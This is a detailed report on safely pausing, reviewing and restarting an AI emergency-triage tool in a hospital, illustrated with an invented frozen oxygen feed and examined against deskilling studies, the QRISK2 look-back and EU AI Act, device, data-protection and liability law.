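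At three in the morning, there may be no spare staff to help with triage. A charge nurse with only one triage nurse knows that pausing the AI could leave her with a queue that never clears, so she will probably leave it running even if she doubts it. In practice she can't use the pause button, even if the hospital has promised in writing that nobody will blame her. Each shift's rota should therefore name the person who moves to triage when the AI is paused.

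A hospital can also gradually lose the ability to pause the system. Suppose the AI cuts triage from five minutes to four, so that one nurse can see 15 patients an hour. A manager whose department has 14 arrivals an hour might reasonably decide that one nurse is enough. During a pause, the nurse can see only 12 patients an hour, and the queue grows by two every hour. Before cutting a triage post, the manager should calculate what would happen with the AI switched off.

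### Drills

ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) are eight checklists for assessing how safely a hospital uses electronic records. The one on contingency planning recommends unannounced downtime drills at least once a year and a small reference card of instructions for staff. It also recommends a written policy on when to declare a downtime and who is in charge, on both the clinical and the technical side, with a paper copy of it in every clinical unit.

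The contingency guide covers the loss of all or part of the record system, while the main new material on AI is in a separate guide about organisational responsibilities. A hospital has to combine the two and change at least one piece of advice. ONC advises hospitals to empty the stores of waiting messages between systems before stopping a connection, so that no data are lost. This is right for laboratory results, but delivering waiting suggestions from a faulty model would put unreliable triage levels on the nurses' screens. Those suggestions should go only to the log.

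If the invented department holds one drill a year, involving one of its five teams of nurses, each team practises once in five years. Short monthly drills at different hours, including nights, would reach all five teams within half a year.

In the American hospital that ransomware shut down, the emergency department had never held a comprehensive downtime drill. Nurses said they had no formal training for downtime. They relied on senior colleagues who had worked before electronic records, and those colleagues became overloaded. According to *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, some staff knew only half of a procedure and improvised the rest, and these problems grew when they handed their work to the next shift. Some drills should therefore run across a shift change.

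A drill can be safer than a real pause because the AI keeps running. The software can hide its suggestions from the triage nurses and show them to one senior nurse, who steps in if a nurse gives level 4 to a patient for whom the model suggests the more urgent level 2. Staff should measure how soon the second triage nurse starts work and the longest time any patient waits for triage. If the second triage nurse takes 20 minutes to arrive, the backlog of 8 patients takes an hour to clear instead of 40 minutes.

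### Whether clinicians lose the skill

Drills teach staff the procedure, but staff may also have become worse at the task itself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, the AI was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to the tool.

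Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but the true fall could be small. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

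The criticisms are serious. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this extra work, rather than the AI, might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, so both the workload and the mix of patients may have changed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which might have helped show whether doctors were rushing or had lost skill.

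The largest falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, and some of the drop may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. In contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds a reassuring sign in a study by Okumura and colleagues. Replying to letters about their paper, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

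If the effect is real, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose an ability. They may instead have looked less carefully, as the researchers also suspect. A triage nurse who has grown used to a second opinion on every patient could also be less careful in the first hour of a pause.

Beyond that, the study applies poorly to triage. Finding a growth on a moving image is a search task, and a doctor can miss one without knowing it. A triage nurse talks to the patient, takes vital signs and chooses a level herself, even when the AI is on, so she keeps practising much of the job. But the Polish doctors still did regular examinations without AI, whereas a nurse whose tool runs on every shift never triages without it, and a newly trained nurse may never have triaged alone. The study is too uncertain to supply a figure for triage, but it gives hospitals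 a good reason to measure how well their own nurses triage without AI.

### Practising without the AI

Staff skill at hand triage also affects when to pause. The charge nurse's basic threshold for pausing was 10%, based on treating an hour with a faulty system as nine times as bad as an hour of needless hand triage. Suppose staff get worse at hand triage, so that an hour of it is twice as bad as before. Running the faulty system is then worse than hand triage by eight of the old units instead of nine, and the threshold rises to 2 / (8 + 2), or 20%. The nurse should then wait for stronger evidence before pausing, even though the software is no safer.

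In a letter about the colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians can safely practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, as long as the institution preserves the skills that people need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and measuring performance separately with and without it.

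Practising without the AI tool adds just over three patient-hours for each hour it is off, or about 25 over an eight-hour shift. Some patients may also get a less suitable triage level than the AI would have suggested, and they bear that risk so that later patients are safer. Practising in quiet hours reduces the harm but doesn't prepare staff for busy times such as 18:30.

A less demanding method is to have the nurse enter her own triage level before the suggestion appears. This takes a few seconds, but she makes a full decision for every patient, and the hospital gets a running record of how well its nurses triage unaided. She may still try less hard because she knows help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment with breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. So the method can replace most practice shifts, but a hospital should still schedule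 some in which no suggestion follows, with a second nurse at triage and a senior nurse watching the hidden suggestions. Newly trained nurses need these shifts most, since they have no earlier way of working to go back to.

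## Checking earlier decisions and restarting

The frozen oxygen feed may have distorted some of the 46 confirmed triage levels in the invented department, and those levels still determine who waits. A *look-back review* is a check, after a pause, of the patients whose triage decisions the fault may have affected. The first step is to identify these patients.

### From a worry to a list

The charge nurse knows only that the triage levels for breathless patients look odd. The informatics lead searches the decision log for the stale reading from 16:59 and finds 13 suggestions that used it. The software withdrew 3 of them, which leaves 10 patients. A nurse can recheck the 8 who are still in the department, and the 2 who have left need a telephone call.

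It is safer to search the log by the reading the model used than by arrival time. Here both methods give the same ten patients, but on a busier evening, a patient who registered at 16:50 might not get a score until 17:10, and a list of arrivals after 17:00 would leave her out.

If the feed had stamped old readings with the current time, it would be harder to tell when the fault began. The informatics lead could then compare the log with the oxygen values that nurses typed into the charts, and look for the last patient for whom the two agreed on a value other than 97%. If that patient arrived at 16:40, the list would grow by about four names. Some of those patients may not need checking, but including them avoids missing anyone who does.

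The nurse should start with the patients whose level may not be urgent enough, so the breathless man at level 3 comes before someone with a sprained ankle. With eight people in one department, a quick walk round is enough to set the order, as with the unfinished cases. Meanwhile, a colleague should ring the two patients who have left, because nobody can see whether they are getting worse. Their charts show whether a doctor examined them before they left. A patient who gave up after a long wait is more worrying than one whom a doctor sent home. The colleague can't measure oxygen by telephone, so if she has any doubt, she should ask the patient to come back or send an ambulance.

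Without a usable log, staff could not tell these ten patients from the other 36 by their charts, so they would have to check all 46. At five minutes each, that would take almost four hours of nursing time instead of 50 minutes. Checking only those 46 would be enough only if somebody could show that the feed was working before the shift began. Otherwise, each earlier day in doubt would add 288 patients. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an interview study in an Australian health district, informatics staff said that they often depended on clinicians to bring them possible cases. Clinicians are unlikely to report a patient who looked well and went home.

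### A look-back across 2,600 practices

British GPs went through a much larger look-back in 2016. QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and doctors use it to decide whether to offer cholesterol-lowering statins. That April, TPP, the company behind the record system SystmOne, found that its built-in version of QRISK2 was misreading some codes in patients' records. Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, that scores since 2009 might be wrong if the calculator had filled in its fields from the record, but that scores from data a doctor had typed in were sound.

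TPP disabled the QRisk2 tool. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* describes the error message that then directed GPs to an online version without the fault. The first lists of affected patients had around 20 names per practice, according to Pulse. By June, TPP estimated that about 100 patients were affected in each of 2,600 practices, or 260,000 to 270,000 people, as Digital Health reported in *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). A hospital should therefore treat its first list of affected patients as provisional.

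NHS England ranked the patients by how much the error might have harmed them. The top group included people not taking statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. People on statins whose score had dropped below 10% ranked lower, presumably because missing a useful drug is worse than taking a needless one. TPP expected GPs to be able to review most patients from their records and to need to see only a "handful" again.

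The new scores used each patient's current data. That was right for deciding what the patient needed next, but it meant nobody could tell how much of a change came from the error and how much from ageing or treatment. A log of the original inputs would also have helped to separate these effects. In the invented department, the nurse treats the breathless man according to the saturation she measures now. Later, the informatics lead reruns the model on the man's stored inputs with the true reading, and the suggestion changes from level 3 to level 2.

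Formal look-back procedures are too slow for the first round of checks. The HSE's *Guideline for Conducting a Look-back Review* (2022), which applies to Ireland's public health service, gives the management team up to five working days to meet. By then the ten patients will probably have gone home or to a ward. The guideline is more useful afterwards, for deciding how far back to check. It reserves look-backs for cases where patients were exposed to a hazard and can still be helped, and it requires a separate review of the causes.

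### Whether a nurse's confirmation is enough

An experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, suggests that the ten patients' levels are worth rechecking even though a nurse has already confirmed each one. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

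A triage nurse has more information than an image provides, since she can see a man struggling for breath. The experiment also used simulated suggestions, and nearly a third of those after the first ten were wrong, so we can't use its figures to predict how many of the ten levels are wrong. But if a wrong suggestion can mislead very experienced readers this often, a nurse's confirmation is a poor reason to skip a five-minute check.

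Overrides need a check too, although they can come last. If a nurse changed the software's level 4 to level 3, the suggestion may still have influenced her, and the patient may belong at level 2. A confirmed level is much stronger evidence if the nurse entered it before the suggestion appeared and read the oxygen saturation from the monitor herself.

### What to tell the patients

NSW Health's *Lookback* (2023), the policy for public hospitals in New South Wales, lists IT systems as a possible cause of a look-back. Where appropriate, hospitals must contact patients individually, at about the same time and before any media attention. They also offer a written apology, name a contact point and record that a clinician discussed the matter with each patient.

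In the invented department, the nurse can tell the eight patients about the error while she rechecks them. She might say that the computer used to help sort patients had a wrong oxygen reading, and that she is measuring theirs again. The hospital can send the letter once it knows more.

With only ten patients, it seems better to tell them all about the fault. They will wonder why a nurse is repeating a measurement, and a patient who knows their reading was wrong may speak up sooner if they feel worse. A hospital could instead tell only the patients whose triage level was wrong, because news of a fault can frighten people who came to no harm. In the QRISK2 case, NHS England wanted practices to inform everyone whose score had a clinically significant error. Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA (2016), stressed that the overall risk was low and advised patients to keep taking their medicines.

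Staff should also admit what they can't know. Some people on statins had a new score below 10%, but the drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could say what their score would have been without it. Geddes passed on advice to explain this to these patients and let them choose whether to stay on statins or try stopping.

Other hospitals may have the same fault without knowing it, so the hospital should report it to the supplier and to an outside body. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, by the journalist Taylor (2026), describes reporting to one such body in the United States, the patient-safety organisation ECRI.

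### Entering decisions made by hand

If the record system fails along with the AI, nurses write their levels on paper and somebody has to type them in later.

Suppose a nurse gives a woman level 2 on a paper form at 18:50. The record system comes back at 20:00, and a clerk types in the form at 21:10. The entry should include both 18:50 and 21:10, and name both the nurse who decided and the clerk who typed. Without the earlier time, the woman would seem to have waited more than two hours for triage. A reader who saw only 18:50 would assume that a doctor who opened the chart at 20:05 could see the level, which was still only on paper then.

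Entering a decision late can put a patient in the wrong place in the queue. Suppose a woman is assigned level 2, and a doctor changes it to level 3 at 20:15. If the level 2 decision isn't entered into the computer until 21:10, the software could treat it as her current level. It should keep both decisions and use the one made most recently. The clerk entering the records shouldn't guess at missing details. If nobody can read a signature, "author unknown" is more useful than a plausible name.

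Patients triaged by hand also need to be labelled in the data, which the hospital will later use to monitor the model. If the AI stays off until 22:30, nurses triage 56 patients by hand (the 8 unfinished cases and 48 new arrivals). A program that counted all 56 as cases where the nurse did not accept the AI's suggestion would show acceptance falling from 89% (41 of 46) to 40% (41 of 102), and somebody might look for a fault that doesn't exist.

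The label matters even more if the supplier retrains the model. The ten patients with the false reading need a different label so the supplier can correct their data or leave them out. Otherwise the model would learn from the breathless man that people with a saturation of 97% can be seriously ill, and it might give oxygen saturation too little weight.

The records of patients triaged by hand during the pause are worth keeping because the model did not influence their care. When the AI is on, a patient with a high risk score may get faster care and recover because of it, which makes the score look too high in the data. Patients from the pause are not a typical sample, since pauses tend to happen on bad evenings. The supplier can allow for that only if it knows which patients they are.

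### Before the AI comes back

The hospital should know why the feed froze before it restarts the AI. If the IT desk gets fresh readings by restarting a connection, the feed could still freeze again tomorrow. TPP traced the QRISK2 errors to missing codes and faulty translation between two coding systems, and the calculator returned to use only after validation. The MHRA also looked into whether other tools in SystmOne had similar problems. The invented hospital should likewise check its sepsis alert, which uses the same oxygen feed.

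The next step is to test the fix on the stored inputs. Suppose the fix is a rule that rejects any oxygen reading taken before the patient registered. The log holds the inputs for 49 suggestions, 36 from before the freeze and 13 from after it. With the new rule, the software should reject the oxygen reading in all 13 later cases and give the same levels as before in the other 36. If it also rejects genuine readings that ambulance crews took on the way in, some of the 36 will change, and the hospital will find out before the rule affects a patient. This rule would block old readings even if nobody learned why the feed froze, which could justify a restart without a known cause.

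A named person then approves the restart, and the log records the name, the time and the evidence. The informatics lead is the natural choice to approve it, but the charge nurse on duty should decide when the system restarts. In the invented department, she waits until 22:30, when the 22:00 handover is over.

Before that, the AI runs silently for two hours. It scores real patients, but the gate sends the scores only to the log while nurses triage by hand. Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, recommend silent trials before a hospital first introduces an AI, and describe running one in the background while clinicians work, with safety indicators set beforehand. The method suits a restart equally well. Silent scores need a distinct label so that any arriving after 22:30 still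 can't reach a screen.

The best check is to compare the oxygen value in the log with the monitor for each of the 24 patients. How often nurses disagree with the AI is harder to interpret. Nurses overrode 11% of suggestions when they could see them, and they will probably disagree more often when they can't, even if the model is working perfectly. A senior nurse should still watch the silent scores and look again at any patient for whom the AI proposes a more urgent level.

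Two hours is enough to detect a frozen feed, because it affects every patient. A fault that affects one patient in a hundred could easily go unnoticed in that time. The hospital would need about 300 patients, or 25 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A silent run can't test whether suggestions reach the right screen or whether a nurse's answer reaches the chart, so the AI should return in stages, for example at one triage desk for the first hour and then at both.

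At 22:30, the department is full of patients whose triage levels nurses chose by hand. If the record system sent them all to the model, a burst of suggestions would appear for people already assessed. The simplest rule is that the AI scores only patients who register after the restart. Someone who registered at 22:25 stays with hand triage. The software should also check for a confirmed level just before it displays a suggestion, because a nurse may have entered one while the model was scoring.

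### The same version, an earlier one or a new one

| Version that returns (invented example) | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same one, 3.2 | The fault was outside the model, as with the frozen feed | The fault returns because somebody misjudged the cause |
| An earlier one, 3.1 | The trouble began with an update | The old version no longer fits the record system |
| A changed one, 3.3 | The model itself is at fault | The change brings new errors |

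A changed version may also need regulatory steps, unless, for example, an American supplier has agreed the change in advance under a change-control plan. What counts as a change isn't always obvious. The supplier's software stays the same if the hospital puts the rule about old oxygen readings into its own integration engine, but if the supplier builds the rule into its product, the hospital is installing a new version, even though the model inside it is still 3.2.

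*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of the system. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as one of three "safe exit" measures for risks that persist and cannot be reduced enough. The second is conditional suspension, which restricts the system to defined uses and resembles a pause for some patients. The third is decommissioning or recall, which resembles withdrawal. These measures address problems found through monitoring and validation, so they would usually begin after a charge nurse had already paused the system.

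Lee and colleagues warn that the AI and the record system depend on each other, which may prevent a quick rollback to an earlier version. They also warn that a sudden change in the AI's behaviour can create new risks, particularly if clinicians have adapted to the newer version. They give no data on how often either problem occurs, but the first is plausible. Version 3.1 could fail, as the thyroid reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital did, if the record system's codes had changed since that version was last used.

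An old version is therefore a real option only if the hospital keeps testing it. Every few months, the informatics lead could run version 3.1 with its own thresholds on recent stored inputs and check that it still reads those inputs correctly. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed, 2026) advises public health agencies to decide in advance what would make them suspend or replace a system. A hospital could sensibly also decide in advance what would make it roll back to an old version, because the choice is harder to make calmly once something has gone wrong.

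If the hospital withdraws the system for good, it should keep the log and a working copy of the model for as long as the law allows, because errors may be found years later. TPP found the QRISK2 errors in 2016, and they went back to 2009.

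## What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the natural place to look for a duty to stop a triage system safely and keep its records, because it mentions a stop button, a safe state and logs. It applies to *providers*, which supply AI systems, and *deployers*, such as hospitals, which use them. Its strictest duties concern systems it classes as *high-risk*. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties, and even after they start, some tools that hospitals are using will be exempt for years.

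### How triage software becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, the dispatch of police, firefighters and medical aid, and emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives clearer examples. A system that ranks patients in an emergency department, without assessing or diagnosing them, is high-risk. So is a chatbot that assesses how urgent a mental health crisis is, but software that only schedules medical appointments is not.

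A triage system remains high-risk even if a nurse confirms every triage level. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose, and that human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems. A provider can exempt a system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as a display that shows rescuers where casualties are and how warm they are without ranking them. But the exemption never covers profiling, which in EU law includes the automated evaluation of a person's health, so a tool that gives each patient a risk score is unlikely to qualify.

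Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside assessor to check it. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or prognosis. The invented department's tool predicts whether a particular patient will die or need intensive care, so it is very probably a medical device. Devices fall into classes from I (lowest risk) to III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. The lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), estimates that high-risk status starts at roughly class IIa.

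A telephone agent like Duke's would be harder to classify under European law. Its callers haven't called an emergency number, and many only want to move an appointment. But a caller on chemotherapy who mentions a slight fever may need emergency care, and an agent that decides how quickly she reaches a nurse is doing something close to triage.

### Two starting dates, and a tool that fits both

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and set new start dates for the duties on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council insisted on fixed dates.

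| | Triage tool that is not a medical device | Triage tool that is a device and needs an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Route into the high-risk category | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 5(d) | Article 6(1) |
| Start of the high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Law under which the provider reports harm to a patient's health | AI Act | Medical device rules |
| Duty to tell patients that AI helps with the decision | Yes | Only if Annex III also applies |

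A triage tool that is a medical device also matches the description in Annex III. The Omnibus requires such a tool to go through the assessment procedure for devices, but it doesn't specify which starting date applies. The European Commission's draft seems to favour the later date, because it puts triage systems under Annex III if they are not devices or if Article 6(1) doesn't apply. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, reads the draft differently in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). On its reading, the two routes run concurrently, so the Annex III duties would start eight months earlier. The Omnibus gives that reading some support, since its rule on procedure assumes that one system can be in both categories.

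The disagreement affects patients' rights. Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's part in a decision that significantly affected them. If triage devices fall only under Article 6(1), the breathless man has neither right under the AI Act.

The European Commission notes that its guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A supplier loses little by planning for December 2027, but if it plans for August 2028 and the earlier deadline applies, it could be eight months late.

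### Tools that hospitals already use

The transitional rule may matter more than either date. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before its starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that if a supplier has lawfully sold a single unit of a type and model by then, it can go on selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements.

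If the supplier of the invented department's tool first sold model 3.2 in 2026, it could install the same model in a new private hospital in 2029, even if the model had no stop button. The rule also exempts deployers, so the private hospital would have no duty under the Act to suspend the model or keep its logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state-run hospital may well count as a public authority, while a private one generally does not, so two hospitals with identical software could have different duties.

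The rule also complicates the choice of version after a pause. If the supplier fixes a fault by releasing model 3.3, and the fix significantly changes the design, the new model has to meet every high-risk requirement. New inputs and a new way of calculating risk would probably count as a significant change, while a check that rejects old oxygen readings probably wouldn't. A supplier could therefore save money by keeping an old design when a new one would be better for patients.

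### The override and the stop

Article 14 covers human oversight, and the Omnibus did not change it. The official online text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand it, watch for anomalies and stay alert to automation bias. They also need two practical powers.

Under point (d), they must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing an output is the hardest of these, because the triage level may already be in the chart. In the invented department, staff have to find the ten doubtful decisions before they can reverse them.

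Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state.

Both powers come with the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 14, oversight measures should also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For triage, the tool's low autonomy supports lighter measures, because a nurse enters every level, but the risk supports stronger ones, because a patient can die if the level is wrong. A provider would struggle to argue that omitting a stop function is proportionate, since a software switch costs little. It could argue more plausibly that a simple switch is enough.

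The provider must either build the oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the hospital to put in place. It could supply the gate that blocks late scores with the product, or instruct the hospital to install one in its integration engine. If the instructions don't cover late scores, the hospital can't easily tell that it needs a gate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A charge nurse who needs a second person's approval to pause the tool arguably lacks that authority, and so does the support arguably fall short if nobody can join the only triage nurse during a pause. But the article leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, so a court would probably intervene only in a clear case.

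*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many organisations treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It calls instead for evidence of a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. In the invented department, the card at the charge nurse's desk covers most of that list.

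### When a hospital has to suspend the tool

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a system. If a hospital has reason to consider that using the tool according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and to inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) without undue delay.

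The threshold is low, because "reason to consider" that something "may" create a risk is much less than proof. This is consistent with the charge nurse's calculation, in which a 10% chance of a fault was enough. But every triage tool will sometimes be wrong, and under EU product law, a risk counts only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

The duty to inform the authority causes a practical problem because most pauses at that threshold turn out to have been needless. If each department paused once a month and reported every pause, the authority would get twelve reports a year from each, nearly all about working software, and the paperwork could make staff slower to pause. The hospital doesn't need permission under the Act to switch off its own tool, so it can pause at once on a suspicion. "Without undue delay" probably leaves time for the IT desk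 to check the feed before the hospital reports, and the hospital can then report if the suspicion remains.

The duty also does not clearly cover the frozen feed, because it depends on use *according to the instructions*, and the supplier might say that giving the tool stale data did not follow them. That argument would hardly help the hospital, because Article 26(4) requires a deployer that controls the input data to make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A reading from 16:59 is not relevant to a man who arrived at 17:40. Either way, the hospital could not lawfully keep the tool running once it knew the feed had frozen.

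Article 26(5) does not specify how to suspend use of a system or when use may resume. A hospital that unplugged the system and left eight patients without a status would still have suspended use.

### Logs, and evidence after a serious incident

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks, help the provider monitor the product after its sale, and help the hospital monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

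The duty covers only logs "under their control". If the tool runs in the supplier's cloud, the log may be there too, and the hospital may have nothing to keep. The hospital would then depend on the supplier for any look-back review, so the contract should give the hospital a copy. The six-month minimum is also short for medicine. The QRISK2 errors went back seven years, and a log kept for the minimum period would have covered only the last few months.

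The European Commission's *Article 73* covers serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone has died, and must then investigate. Under paragraph 6, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

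The Act has no general rule about preserving evidence after a fault, but it does require the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system. Once the provider has informed them, the Act doesn't forbid the change. A pause is not such an investigation, so the requirement doesn't cover it. The requirement applies to a hospital only if it can't reach the provider, so it doesn't normally prevent the hospital's IT desk from restarting the oxygen connection and wiping the traces of the freeze.

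Providers of medical devices report an incident under Article 73 only if it infringes fundamental rights. Other incidents go through the rules for the sector, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. If the breathless man collapsed in the waiting room, the provider of the triage device would report under device law, and Article 73(6) would not apply.

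Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone that part of the Act. But the rules that make a system high-risk were postponed, so providers probably do not yet have to file reports about high-risk triage systems.

### The medical device rules, now and after reform

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to triage software that counts as a device, regardless of what happens to the AI Act. The software must have appropriate means to eliminate the risks arising from a single fault or reduce them as far as possible. Makers must also reduce the risk that their software interacts badly with the computer systems around it. A tool that accepts the same oxygen reading for 13 patients in a row without a warning seems to meet both requirements poorly. A stop function could be part of the solution, but so could an automatic check on the age of each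 reading. The Regulation doesn't specifically require a stop function and leaves the choice to the maker.

The Regulation covers much of what Article 73 leaves out about incidents. Makers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and face nearly the same ban on altering a device during an investigation before telling the authorities. So the AI Act's exception for devices doesn't remove the duty to preserve evidence, although here too the duty falls on the maker, not the hospital.

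Device makers have complained about having to follow both the AI Act and medical device law. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament wanted to move all the product laws, including those on medical devices, to a part of the AI Act where very few of the Act's articles apply directly. The final text moved only machinery. Medical devices stay under the AI Act, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt further rules that can limit particular duties where device law already gives equal or better protection.

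Those rules can limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not Articles 26 and 73, so they cannot remove the hospital's duty to suspend a risky tool. They are also fairly unlikely to limit the stop button in Article 14, because the Commission would have to find a requirement in device law that protects patients at least as well, and a general duty to deal with faults is less specific than a requirement for a stop button.

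A second reform, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could change more. It would revise the device rules to make them the main rulebook for medical AI. Lölfing, quoted by Eglovitch, says the normal device approval would cover the AI requirements, with no separate process under the AI Act. In June 2026 this was still a proposal, and he expected the details to depend on the final revision.

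The EU's approach to machinery suggests what might happen with medical devices. The Commission has to add the AI Act's requirements on design, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports to the machinery rules, but Article 26 is not among them. If the EU treated medical devices the same way, suppliers would still have to build in a stop, but hospitals could lose the only provision that requires them to use it.

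### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the decision log because the log contains data about patients' health. The hospital may keep personal data only as long as it needs them, which is a reason to delete log entries. But it must also protect the data against accidental loss, destruction or damage, so the pause needs to be designed carefully.

The second duty may be the best argument in current law against cutting the power. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the accidental loss or alteration of personal data. If a badly designed halt destroyed the last minutes of the log, that could count as a breach, and the hospital would have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority unless the breach was unlikely to put patients at risk. The loss could put them at risk if staff could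 no longer identify the ten who needed another look.

However, a regulator is unlikely to be concerned by the loss of a few entries that had no effect on care. If the log never recorded what the nurse saw, that information was not lost, so the GDPR does more to protect existing records than to require new ones.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if somebody else draws strongly on it. In the invented department, nurses accepted 41 of 46 suggestions. That alone doesn't show that they drew strongly on the software, because a good tool and a good nurse should usually agree, and the nurse has examined the patient. If nurses accepted levels without looking, the hospital's legal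 position would be much weaker, and the log would contain evidence that they had done so.

Hospitals normally have to assess the privacy risks of a tool like this before they introduce it, and Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires them to use the provider's information in that assessment. The assessment would be a good place to plan how to pause the system and how long to keep its log. The details may still change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU split the AI changes from a larger package, whose proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

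### If a patient sues

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect. A hospital that only uses the software is not the manufacturer, and claims against it for poor care follow national law. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date.

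The Directive's rules on evidence give suppliers a strong reason to keep good logs. Suppose the breathless man is harmed and sues the supplier. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The supplier may also have to present that evidence in a form he can understand. If the supplier fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise.

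A supplier can disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so one that never had the log is in a different position from one that refuses to hand it over. But missing records may still count against it. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured man to prove his case, he needs to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. A supplier can defend itself with a log that shows a stale reading from the hospital's own feed, but it may have no such evidence if the log lost the last ten minutes before the halt.

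The AI Act can also affect the case, because a court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. Once the high-risk duties apply to a triage tool, a missing stop could count as such a breach if Article 14 required one. The meaning of "safe state" could then determine whether the claimant has to prove the defect.

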